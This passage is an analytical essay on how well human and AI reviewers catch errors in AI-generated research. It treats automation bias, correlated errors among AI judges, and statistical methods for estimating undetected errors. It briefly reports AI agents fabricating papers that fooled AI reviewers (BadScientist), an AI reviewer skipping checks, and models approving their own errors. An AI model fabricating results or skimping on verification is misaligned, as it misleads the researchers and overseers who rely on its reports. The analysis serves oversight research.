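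In the three-round example, suppose that only half of the original subtle flaws ever come to light, and that the company trains away every kind of flaw that anyone notices without affecting the rest. Of the original 100 drafts, that leaves 50 sound ones and 5 with flaws that nobody will notice. If new drafts have the same mix, 5/55 or 9.1% of them are wrong, up from 5% with such flaws at the start. Reviewers find no errors and customers don't complain, so the company has no commercial reason to do more.

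The crucial assumption is that fixing the visible flaws does nothing about the others. But a model that learns to run controls and admit failures on work that people can check may do the same on work they can't. Greenblatt thinks relying on this kind of generalization would probably solve most or all of the problem, provided the models aren't secretly working against their developers. However, companies may instead collect better training data for the tasks that earn them money, which might do little for research where experts disagree about what is right. Greenblatt doubts that commercial incentives alone will be enough for that kind of work.

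## Whether human and AI reviewers can keep up

Reviewers must find the errors that training leaves in a model's papers, and people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. If serious errors become uncommon as author models improve, human reviewers may miss a larger share of them, even if the errors are no more subtle than before.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

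This seems to happen because people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and need stronger evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings stays about the same.

Professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, so cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 as one set, in which half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the later reading, according to a summary of the research, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar results for airport security staff, and for drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards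 are rare.

The effect alone would not make undetected errors more common. With Wolfe's figures, 10,000 displays give these results:

| | Half contain a target | 1% contain a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Targets missed | 350 | 30 |
| Targets missed if the share had stayed at 7% | 350 | 7 |

When targets were fifty times rarer, people missed about four times the share of them. The undetected error rate, u, would therefore fall as the raw error rate, e, fell, but more slowly. For this effect alone to raise u, the miss rate would have to more than double each time e halved. Averaged over the range that Wolfe tested, the miss rate grew by about 29% each time the frequency of targets halved.

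The effect could matter more if the errors were also getting harder to find. If e halves but the remaining errors are subtle enough to raise the miss rate by 80%, u falls by 10%. If reviewers also become less vigilant and the miss rate rises by a further 29%, u rises by about 16% instead.

None of these studies tested people who review papers. Kunar and colleagues discarded answers that took longer than ten seconds, but a reviewer may spend hours on a manuscript and must judge its importance as well as its accuracy. Reviewers also seldom know how common serious errors are. The closest evidence in this field comes from an AI reviewer, which usually skipped its checks when Lijo told it that errors were rare.

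Restoring vigilance without causing false alarms is hard. In one experiment, Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. Those participants then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and got no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. False feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses. Emphasizing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses. In earlier research that Kunar and colleagues cite, forcing people to slow down made little difference, but having two people search the same image helped.

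### When an AI has already approved the paper

A second reviewer helps less if the first reviewer's verdict influences the second. One such influence is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision-support software.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures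 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A similar effect could remove most of the benefit of adding a person to an AI review. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors, and a person working alone would catch 30% of the other 40. Together they should catch 72. If the AI's approval reduced the person's catch rate by the same proportion as wrong suggestions reduced the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy, the person and the AI would catch 63. With the smaller drop among very experienced radiologists, they would catch 67. An editor could avoid some of this loss by asking for the person's assessment before showing them the AI's.

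The radiologists' figures don't apply directly to peer review, because they come from a test with a pretend AI that had a high error rate, and because rating an image is different from judging an argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language might make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

### More papers than people can read

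Even a vigilant reviewer will catch few errors in a paper they have no time to read. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. Monthly submissions doubled over the next eight years, to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

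Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make research faster. On October 1, arXiv introduced a stricter limit on how often people can submit, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submission figures include work done without AI and do not measure how many papers are wrong.

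Gusev and Bernal Neira ran agent swarms that produced work faster than the two of them could check it. In one run, the agents wrote more notes in the first day than the researchers could read in a week. Checking the whole collection would take an estimated seven months or more, assuming three working days for each of the 45 potential papers and eight laboratory programs, or 159 working days in total. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is too short for a careful check of a full draft.

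Reviewers would not be able to tell at a glance which of these papers deserve attention. Most of the claimed advances are modest extensions of published results, such as a sharper bound for a known class of problems, but most published research in these fields is similarly modest. A reviewer can discard nonsense in minutes but has to work through a plausible derivation to find out whether it is correct.

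Other researchers also have too little time for checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 US and UK scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. They also mention ScientistTwo, an AI research system that generated 86 papers. Its builders relied mainly on AI reviewers to assess the papers, and human reviewers read only 33. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), validating AI-generated ideas is now the biggest question facing science funders.

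A shortage of time can lower the detection rate, d, even if the errors don't change. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, 40% of which are wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of the wrong ones, leaving 80 undetected. AI then doubles the number of papers and halves the raw error rate, so there are still 400 wrong papers, but reviewers have half as much time for each paper. Lijo's model of checking time treats a full-length check as two half-length checks in a row, each with the same miss rate. Together they miss 20%, so one alone misses the square root of 20%, or about 45%. About 179 wrong papers now go undetected, more than twice as many as before, even though the raw error rate has halved.

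Reviewers who run out of time may not admit it. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that rewarding people for how much they review would tempt them to sign off on work they had not read. Other people can't tell from a signature whether the reviewer has read the paper.

### How careless review could become normal

Conferences can keep producing reviews as submissions grow. ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, almost four per paper, according to figures cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). These counts don't measure how carefully reviewers checked the papers' claims.

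Liu and colleagues use a mathematical game to show how authors and reviewers could end up with bad habits. Authors choose between a low-effort paper designed to get accepted and more exploratory research whose value is harder to recognize, while reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and judging it by superficial signs of quality. Both groups gradually adopt whichever practice brings them the greater reward.

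The author's choice depends on what reviewers are doing. Suppose that acceptance is worth 10 points to an author, an exploratory paper costs 4 points to produce, and a paper designed for acceptance costs 1. The chances of acceptance and the resulting average payoffs are:

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance, exploratory paper | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of acceptance, paper designed for acceptance | 10% | 60% |
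| Author's payoff, exploratory paper | 1 | 0 |
| Author's payoff, paper designed for acceptance | 0 | 5 |

If y is the share of reviews that are superficial, the advantage of designing a paper for acceptance is:

advantage = −1 + 6y

The expected return on such papers becomes positive once more than a sixth of reviews are superficial. If AI halves the points deducted for producing one, from 1 to 0.5, the threshold falls to a twelfth. If AI eliminates the deduction, their expected return matches that of exploratory work even when every review is careful, despite their much lower chance of acceptance.

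Reviewers have a similar threshold. Superficial review saves time, and it saves more when low-effort papers increase the workload. If both groups are below their thresholds, exploratory research and careful review reinforce each other, while above them low-effort papers and superficial review do. A reviewer who then returns to careful checking takes on all the extra work but changes little, so good intentions alone may not restore the old habits. Liu and colleagues find that audits and rewards for careful reviewing can restore them. Even temporary support can have a lasting effect if it moves enough people back across the boundary.

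Liu and colleagues used illustrative inputs, like those in the table, and did not fit the model to data. They describe it as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast for any conference. The model measures harm by lost scientific value, not the number of errors. But if superficial reviewers also catch fewer errors, the shift would lower d even if the errors became no subtler. The feedback would weaken if there were more reviewers or claims became easier to check, and AI reviewers might help with both.

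### How many independent reviewers a panel contains

AI reviewers are cheap enough to review every paper. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, GPT-5.5 reviewed each psychology paper for about 30 cents. At that price, reviewing every paper submitted to arXiv in September 2026 once would cost about $12,000. An editor could afford several reviews of each paper, but extra reviewers only help if they catch errors the others miss.

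Statisticians measure overlap between judges with the correlation between their errors, ρ. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about another's, and 1 if the judges always make mistakes on the same items. The average of k judges is less noisy than a single judgment, but correlation reduces the benefit. The number of independent judges that would give an equally reliable average is:

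n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, and to only one if their errors are perfectly correlated. As the number of judges (k) grows, the effective number of independent judges (n_eff) approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so adding similar judges improves a panel only up to that limit.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation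 could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, but would almost always have been right if the models' errors were independent.

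Judging sentences is very different from reviewing papers. The models were wrong about a third of the time, partly because they marked contradictions where people did not, and some sentences can be read in more than one way. The effective number of independent judges, 2.18, is also only a summary. If the nine judges had behaved exactly like 2.18 independent ones with the same average error rate, all of them would have been wrong on about 86 items, but they were all wrong on only 51.

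*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar result with newer models, which were asked which of two responses was better. The main panel had ten judges, made by running five small open models with two different sets of instructions. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

The same study also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so using all three was equivalent to using about 1.4 models with independent errors. Leading models from different developers shared errors about as often as models from the same developer did, so choosing a reviewer model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

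For two reviewers who each miss a share m of errors, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

The table applies this to reviewers who each miss 20%, assuming that their misses have the correlations measured in these studies.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation, ρ | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 5.1% |
| Average pair in Kohli's panel | 0.391 | 10.3% |
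| Leading models from different developers | 0.56 | 13.0% |

Small models make more mistakes than leading ones, and the small open model looks like the best partner in this table only because every reviewer is given the same miss rate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9 for the leading models alone. Its majority vote was 91.5% accurate on the first dataset, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok trio. On a second dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was ahead by 71.3% to 68.0%.

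A human may be a more useful partner than another model. Kohli put the effective number at 5.79 for human annotators and 2.18 for the nine models on the same sentences. But a human reviewer who copies an AI's assessment adds little independent judgment, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people already use language models to help write conference reviews.

### Models that accept their own errors

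The overlap can be greatest when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then judge wrong answers from all six. The models judged each answer in a new session and were not told which model had written it.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of the other models. After adjustment for differences in how leniently the models judge and how convincing their wrong answers are, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the model had written it. A model that would accept 60% of comparable errors by others would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

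This may not be favoritism. Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the question again without seeing the original answer, and 79.0% of the time they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. A model that misreads an image once will probably misread it again. Similarly, a model that misunderstands a statistical method when writing a paper may misunderstand it the same way when reviewing it.

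Over five rounds of checking and revising their own answers, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were initially wrong, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of those answers were still wrong at the end but had been approved.

A more specific check worked better. Jin and colleagues turned the disagreement between two possible answers into a narrow question about the image, and had the model respond without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. A reviewer of a paper could similarly ask for an observation that would distinguish the paper's explanation from a rival one, such as the result of a particular control. The study tested only small models on medical images, so leading models may accept fewer of their own errors in text.

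Gusev and Bernal Neira took some precautions against shared errors. Every result had to pass a review by a new agent with no memory of the work, and models from one developer checked some of the work done by models from another. The agents found every error that the researchers know about, including major ones, before any person had looked at the work. The researchers have not done a full human review of the work, so they can't say what the agents missed.

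### What different reviewers add

Pooling reviewers can still help a great deal. Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's study caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, while the best single system caught 71. The general-purpose models caught 91 without the two commercial review tools. But the systems tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently at their measured rates, the chance of all eleven missing any given error would have been about 0.015%, and the pool should have caught all 100.

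Adding judges barely helped Kohli's panel, while pooling systems in Litvak caught 22 more errors. One reason is that Kohli used majority votes, while Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it. Suppose three independent reviewers each catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of sound papers. If one flag is enough, they catch 94% of errors but flag 27% of sound papers. If two must agree, they catch 65% of errors and flag only 3% of sound papers. Majority voting also misses any error that only one kind of reviewer can see.

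The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Pooling all of these comments can make up for a shortage of people to find errors, but there may then be too few people to decide which comments are right.

Reviewer models also improve over time, though not with every release. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 missed 29 of Litvak's errors, down from 44 for GPT-5.4. If the papers stayed the same, that would reduce undetected errors by about a third. But Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. Opus 4.8 also made fewer comments (227 versus 310), so it may have been more selective. Newer models have since replaced these, including GPT-6 Astra, which did most of the reviewing for Gusev and Bernal Neira.

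Better reviewers reduce undetected errors only if the errors don't become harder to find just as fast. The improvement from using GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.4 as the reviewer would disappear if GPT-5.5 were about 1.5 times as likely to miss a new author model's errors as the old one's. An editor who upgrades both models at once has to test the new reviewer on the new author model's errors.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

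A reviewer can find a serious problem and still recommend the paper. Liu and colleagues describe a study, BadScientist, in which AI agents fabricated papers without running any experiments. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns about a paper but still scored it high enough for acceptance.

The researchers designed the fabricated papers to fool reviewers, so ordinary papers would probably not be accepted at the same rate. The mismatch between comments and scores could still occur with honest papers. An AI reviewer may list strengths and weaknesses, then assign a score that reflects the general impression. If so, a fatal flaw counts as one weakness among several. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which rewriting a paper more persuasively, without changing the reported content, changed its AI review scores.

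If an editor looks only at the score, the effective detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice times the share of noticed errors that lead to rejection or repair. Suppose 20% of submitted papers contain a serious error, and reviewers notice 80% of those errors. If every noticed error leads to rejection or repair, 4% of all submitted papers get through review with a serious error. If only half do, the effective detection rate falls to 40%, and 12% of submitted papers get through with one. A test that counts the errors mentioned in reviews would give the same result in both cases.

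Gusev and Bernal Neira gave the agent swarms a stricter rule, which was to correct any problem they found in old or new results. In one project, the agents wrote a program that produces bounds for optimization problems and certificates that a second program can check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired it, rechecked every certificate and withdrew the original claim. Only 188 of the old certificates passed, and a new run certified 203 problems. A bound whose old certificate failed could still be correct, but that certificate no longer counted as proof.

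An editor could likewise ignore a paper's score until the author has answered every serious objection. This would prevent a high average score from hiding reviewers' warnings, but authors would also have to answer mistaken objections. In Dong's tests, the model that found the most defects also flagged a third of the correct programs.

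## Estimating the errors nobody caught

An editor who acts on every objection still knows nothing about the errors that no reviewer noticed. To estimate how many there are, the editor needs more information, such as a test of the reviewers or a closer look at some of the papers.

### Planting known errors

An editor can measure the detection rate, d, by planting serious errors in some papers and counting how many the reviewers catch. Dividing the caught error rate by d gives an estimate of the raw error rate, e. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find real errors in 12% of ordinary papers. The estimate of e is then 12% ÷ 0.60 = 20%, and the estimate of the undetected error rate, u, is 20% − 12% = 8%.

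This calculation uses only flags that someone has confirmed. If nobody has time to confirm them, the editor also needs the false alarm rate, f, measured on sound papers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to reviewed papers, it is:

e = (share of papers flagged − f) / (d − f)

If reviewers flag 25% of papers, detect 60% of those with errors (d) and wrongly flag 10% of those without (f), then the share of papers with errors (e) is (25 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 30%. Ignoring the false alarms would give 25/60, or about 42%.

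Both estimates are too low if planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. In the first example, suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones. Finding errors in 12% of papers then means e is 40%, not 20%, and u is 28%, not 8%. The number of planted errors may matter too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* plants at most four errors in each copy of a paper, to keep the copies closer to real papers, but warns that its mix of errors may still differ from the natural one.

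An average detection rate can mislead even if planted and natural errors are equally hard to catch on average. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) considered a proofreader who reads a text several times, with an average 90% chance of catching a misprint on each reading. If all misprints are equally easy to see, 0.01% survive four readings. But "adn" is easier to spot than a slip in a long German title or a wrong equation number. In one of Tierney's examples with varying difficulty, about 0.22% survive because the proofreader keeps missing the same hard misprints. That is 22 times as many as when all misprints are equally easy to see.

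Tierney suggests sorting errors into groups of similar difficulty. Litvak describes a way to do this for papers, in which each error found counts as ten if reviewers catch 10% of errors of that kind. The result depends heavily on luck, since finding one such error gives an estimate of ten and finding none gives zero. The method also fails for errors that no reviewer catches. Planting such errors would show that reviewers miss them, but not how many occur naturally, because zero finds divided by a detection rate of zero is undefined. If a further 10% of papers in the first example contained only such errors, e would be 30% and u would be 18%, but the editor's estimates would still be 20% and 8%.

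A detection rate measured on one model's work may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same detection and false alarm rates for both models widened that apparent gap to 33 points.

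The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The difference between its detection and false alarm rates was about 9 percentage points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. The correction divides by that difference, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in the other figures. When Fiedler measured the judge separately on each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its margin of error was too wide to be useful.

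### Comparing two reviewers

If two reviewers check the same text independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate without any planted errors. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals: they mark the ones they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. George Pólya applied it to misprints in "Probabilities in Proofreading" (1976), and Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* sets out the derivation. Suppose a text contains M errors, and two proofreaders have chances p and q of finding each one. The first finds about A = pM errors, the second finds about B = qM, and both find about C = pqM of the same ones. The unknown chances cancel out:

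M ≈ A × B / C

If the first proofreader finds 30 errors (A), the second finds 24 (B), and 20 of those are the same (C), the second has found two-thirds of the first one's errors. The second's 24 errors should therefore be about two-thirds of all the errors, which gives an estimated total of 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. Together the proofreaders found 34 different errors, so about two remain unseen.

The estimate of unseen errors is sensitive to chance. If the proofreaders had shared 18 errors instead of 20, the estimate would be four unseen errors, and if they had shared 22, it would be less than one. If they had shared none, the formula would divide by zero. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimated total becomes proportionally more reliable as the number of errors grows, if the proofreaders work independently.

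Reviewers who share a blind spot are not independent. Suppose the text contains 15 more errors that neither proofreader can see. The true total is now 51, with 17 errors uncaught instead of two, but A, B and C are the same, so the estimate is still 36.

Shared misses cause the same problem even when each reviewer catches some errors of every kind. Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 80 of 100 errors, and their misses are as strongly correlated as the mistakes of leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Both then miss the same 13 errors, so together they find 87, of which 73 are found by both. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 73 = 87.7, which suggests that fewer than one error remains unfound.

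Reviewers who never influence each other can still produce an estimate that is too low, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose two reviewers check a text with 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 30% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds 24 errors and 18 of those are found by both, which gives an estimated total of 32. Together they have found 30 different errors, so the estimate implies that two remain, when the true number is ten.

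The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on mathematics and the other on citations, each might find 20 errors and share only two, which gives an estimate of 200 even if there are far fewer. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom report the same one. In Pólya's calculation with 20 shared errors, adding six different false alarms to each proofreader's list would raise the estimate from 36 to 54, so someone has to confirm the reported errors before the estimate is calculated.

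Adding more reviewers doesn't reveal what all of them miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts, by people and by language models, to select relevant records for a literature review. All nine kept 84 of the 316 relevant records, while seven records were each kept in only one attempt. People had found all seven, so comparing only the language models would not have shown that they missed these records. The researchers could confirm a record as relevant only if at least one of four original searches through the records had selected it, so the overlap can't show how many relevant records all four missed.

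### What a clean check shows

Suppose a reviewer checks n randomly chosen papers and finds no errors. If the caught error rate were c, the chance of this happening would be (1 − c)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when c is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper bound on the caught error rate with 95% confidence. The bound on the raw error rate is larger, because the reviewer may have missed errors:

e ≤ about 3 / (n × d)

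If a reviewer finds no errors in 30 papers, the rate of caught errors is below about 10%. If the reviewer detects 30% of errors, the total error rate e could be as high as a third, and the uncaught error rate u as high as 23%. If the reviewer detects 80%, e could be at most 12.5%. Showing that e is below 5% would take 75 clean papers at 80% detection and 200 at 30%. The same clean result is therefore weaker evidence if a new model's errors are harder to catch. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no errors in a partial check, but using that result to bound the error rate would require an estimate of what share of errors they would have noticed.

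If a check has no chance of detecting an error, a clean result puts no upper limit on how many such errors remain. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so it had little or no chance of catching these defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the quality check didn't use the judge's notes and passed every conversation.

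### Auditing a random sample

A deep audit gives auditors the code, data and logs, and enough time to use them. Auditing a random sample of papers that passed review gives an estimate of r, the share of passed papers that contain serious errors. Multiplying r by the share of papers that pass gives u, the share of all reviewed papers that contain serious errors and pass. Suppose reviewers pass 900 of 1,000 papers, and auditors find serious errors in 6 of 60 chosen at random from the 900. The estimate of r is 10%, and the estimate of u is 0.90 × 10% = 9%. With only 60 papers audited, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 5% to 20%.

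Auditors miss errors too. If they catch only 70% of the errors in these papers, the corrected estimate of u is 9% ÷ 0.70, or about 13%. Planting errors is one way to measure the auditors' detection rate, although the planted errors may again be too easy to catch.

It is tempting to audit the most suspicious papers instead of a random sample, since this finds more errors for the same work. But it doesn't show how common errors are in the other papers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the papers that nobody audits. If the audited papers are a share b of all papers and contain a share R of all the errors, that rate is:

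e × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Suppose the overall error rate, e, is 20%, and the most suspicious quarter of papers contains 60% of the errors. The error rate among the other three quarters is then 0.20 × 0.40 / 0.75, or 10.7%. The editor has to know e to calculate this, and one way to estimate e is to check a random sample of papers.

The benefit of picking suspicious papers more accurately also depends on e. Raising R from 60% to 70% lowers the error rate among the unaudited papers by 2.7 percentage points if e is 20%, but only by 0.7 points if e is 5%. The improvement could therefore be smaller on a newer model's papers because the model makes fewer errors, even if auditors are just as good at choosing what to check.

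### Replication and later evidence

Repeating a study with new data can expose errors that no reading of the paper would reveal. To estimate how many findings are wrong from the share that fail to replicate, researchers also need to know how often correct findings fail. In the psychology replication project that reproduced 36% of results, 64% failed. Suppose 95% of wrong findings fail. If 10% of correct findings also fail, the formula for false alarms gives (64 − 10)/(95 − 10), so about 64% of the findings are wrong. If 40% of correct findings fail, perhaps because the new studies were too small, about 44% are wrong. Some of these wrong findings would be due to chance rather than author error.

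Repeating the computations takes fewer resources, but the results depend on the materials available. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of 26%. In another study, a researcher tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers from the text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. Missing data or an unclear description can prevent someone from reproducing a correct paper, but failed attempts can still show auditors where to look. An AI agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational physics papers raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

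Other errors become apparent only when someone uses the result or makes a new observation. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, a 2025 study of papers withdrawn from arXiv, excluded cases in which a reader was unlikely to find the error from the manuscript. Examples include bugs in code, unreliable raw data, an error in an important source and problems revealed by new observations.

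Retractions lag because someone first has to depend on the result or try to repeat it, notice a conflict, and rule out a mistake of their own. They then have to convince the authors or the journal, which may investigate before it acts. Publishing the conflicting result as a paper adds more time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite average delays of nine to eighteen months between submission and publication. They also report that journals retract at most a few papers per thousand, but that figure is not an estimate of r because many errors never lead to a retraction.

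Newer papers look more reliable than older ones because there has been less time to find their errors. Suppose that each year, readers discover 10% of the wrong papers that haven't yet been caught. They will have found 10% of the wrong papers after one year and about 41% after five. If two models made errors equally often, but one model's papers were five years old and the other's were one year old, the older model would appear to make errors about four times as often. Comparing papers at the same age avoids this bias, but by the time enough errors have been found, developers may have replaced both models.

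### Counting mistakes in published AI papers

An AI checker can search old papers for errors without waiting for anyone to use them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues randomly sampled 2,500 papers from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. The ICLR sample covered 2018 to 2025, and the other two covered shorter periods. GPT-5 searched each paper for objective mistakes, then checked its findings in a second pass to remove false alarms.

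The 316 flags that experts examined came from 60 papers. The experts confirmed 83.2% of the flags, which is the checker's precision. To measure how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had written. The checker caught an average of 60% of these over three runs.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Correcting for its precision (83.2%) and the share of planted mistakes it caught (60%) gives 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the planted mistakes may not be typical and all 60 papers in the precision test had at least one flag for a potentially substantive mistake.

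One example is an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control that used a formula that doesn't apply when a controller always chooses the same action in the same situation. A human expert agreed with the checker and judged that the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The paper had passed peer review about five years before the team ran the checker.

The number of flags per paper rose at all three venues:

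| Venue | Earliest papers | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–2023) | 5.5 |

Longer papers don't fully explain the increase, since it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers. The team used the same checker for every year, so changes to the checker can't explain it either. But the checker may have worked better on newer papers, and the team did not report precision and detection rates by year, which would help show whether it did. If the number of real mistakes and the precision had stayed the same, the detection rate would have had to rise by 55%, for example from 48% to 75%, to account for the change at NeurIPS. A rise that large seems unlikely, so newer papers probably contain more mistakes.

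This could mean that authors have become more careless, but the papers had all passed peer review, so reviewers may instead be catching fewer mistakes. Most of the mistakes were minor, although the share of papers flagged for a potentially substantive mistake also rose.

### Why a better checker finds more errors

Errors can appear more common in newer papers when researchers check those papers with a better tool. Google's Paper Assistant Tool splits a paper into sections, uses more computing on the difficult ones and combines the findings. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested it on 29 natural errors in mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 16 of them when given a single request, while the tool, using the same model, caught 26.

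Someone who used the single request on old papers and the full tool on new ones would therefore find 63% more errors in the new papers even if both sets were equally flawed. If the new papers contained a third fewer errors, the count would still rise slightly. Running the full tool on both sets avoids this problem, as long as it detects errors equally well in each.

The 29 errors come from SPOT, a collection of errors that authors or journals have acknowledged. They are more realistic than planted errors, but someone eventually found all of them. The tool's 90% detection rate may therefore be too high for errors that nobody has found yet. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which describes SPOT, warns that the papers in the collection may contain other, unrecorded errors.

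A checker that raises more false alarms can also make errors appear to increase. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models whether articles contained clear errors in their research methods. Among the articles from the journal *Humanities* for which they gave a usable answer, two of the models answered yes for 58% and the third for 97%. Thelwall looked at claims about 30 articles from the full set of journals. Only two of the claims seemed to plausibly identify more than minor errors, and both were too complex to be sure about.

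Better checkers can also reduce the number of errors reviewers find, if authors use them first. Jayaram and colleagues offered their tool to authors before submission to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Of the 733 who answered a survey, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps in their theory. If they fixed those gaps, reviewers would find fewer errors, and the remaining ones would be those that the tool or the authors had missed.

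### Measuring a change between two generations

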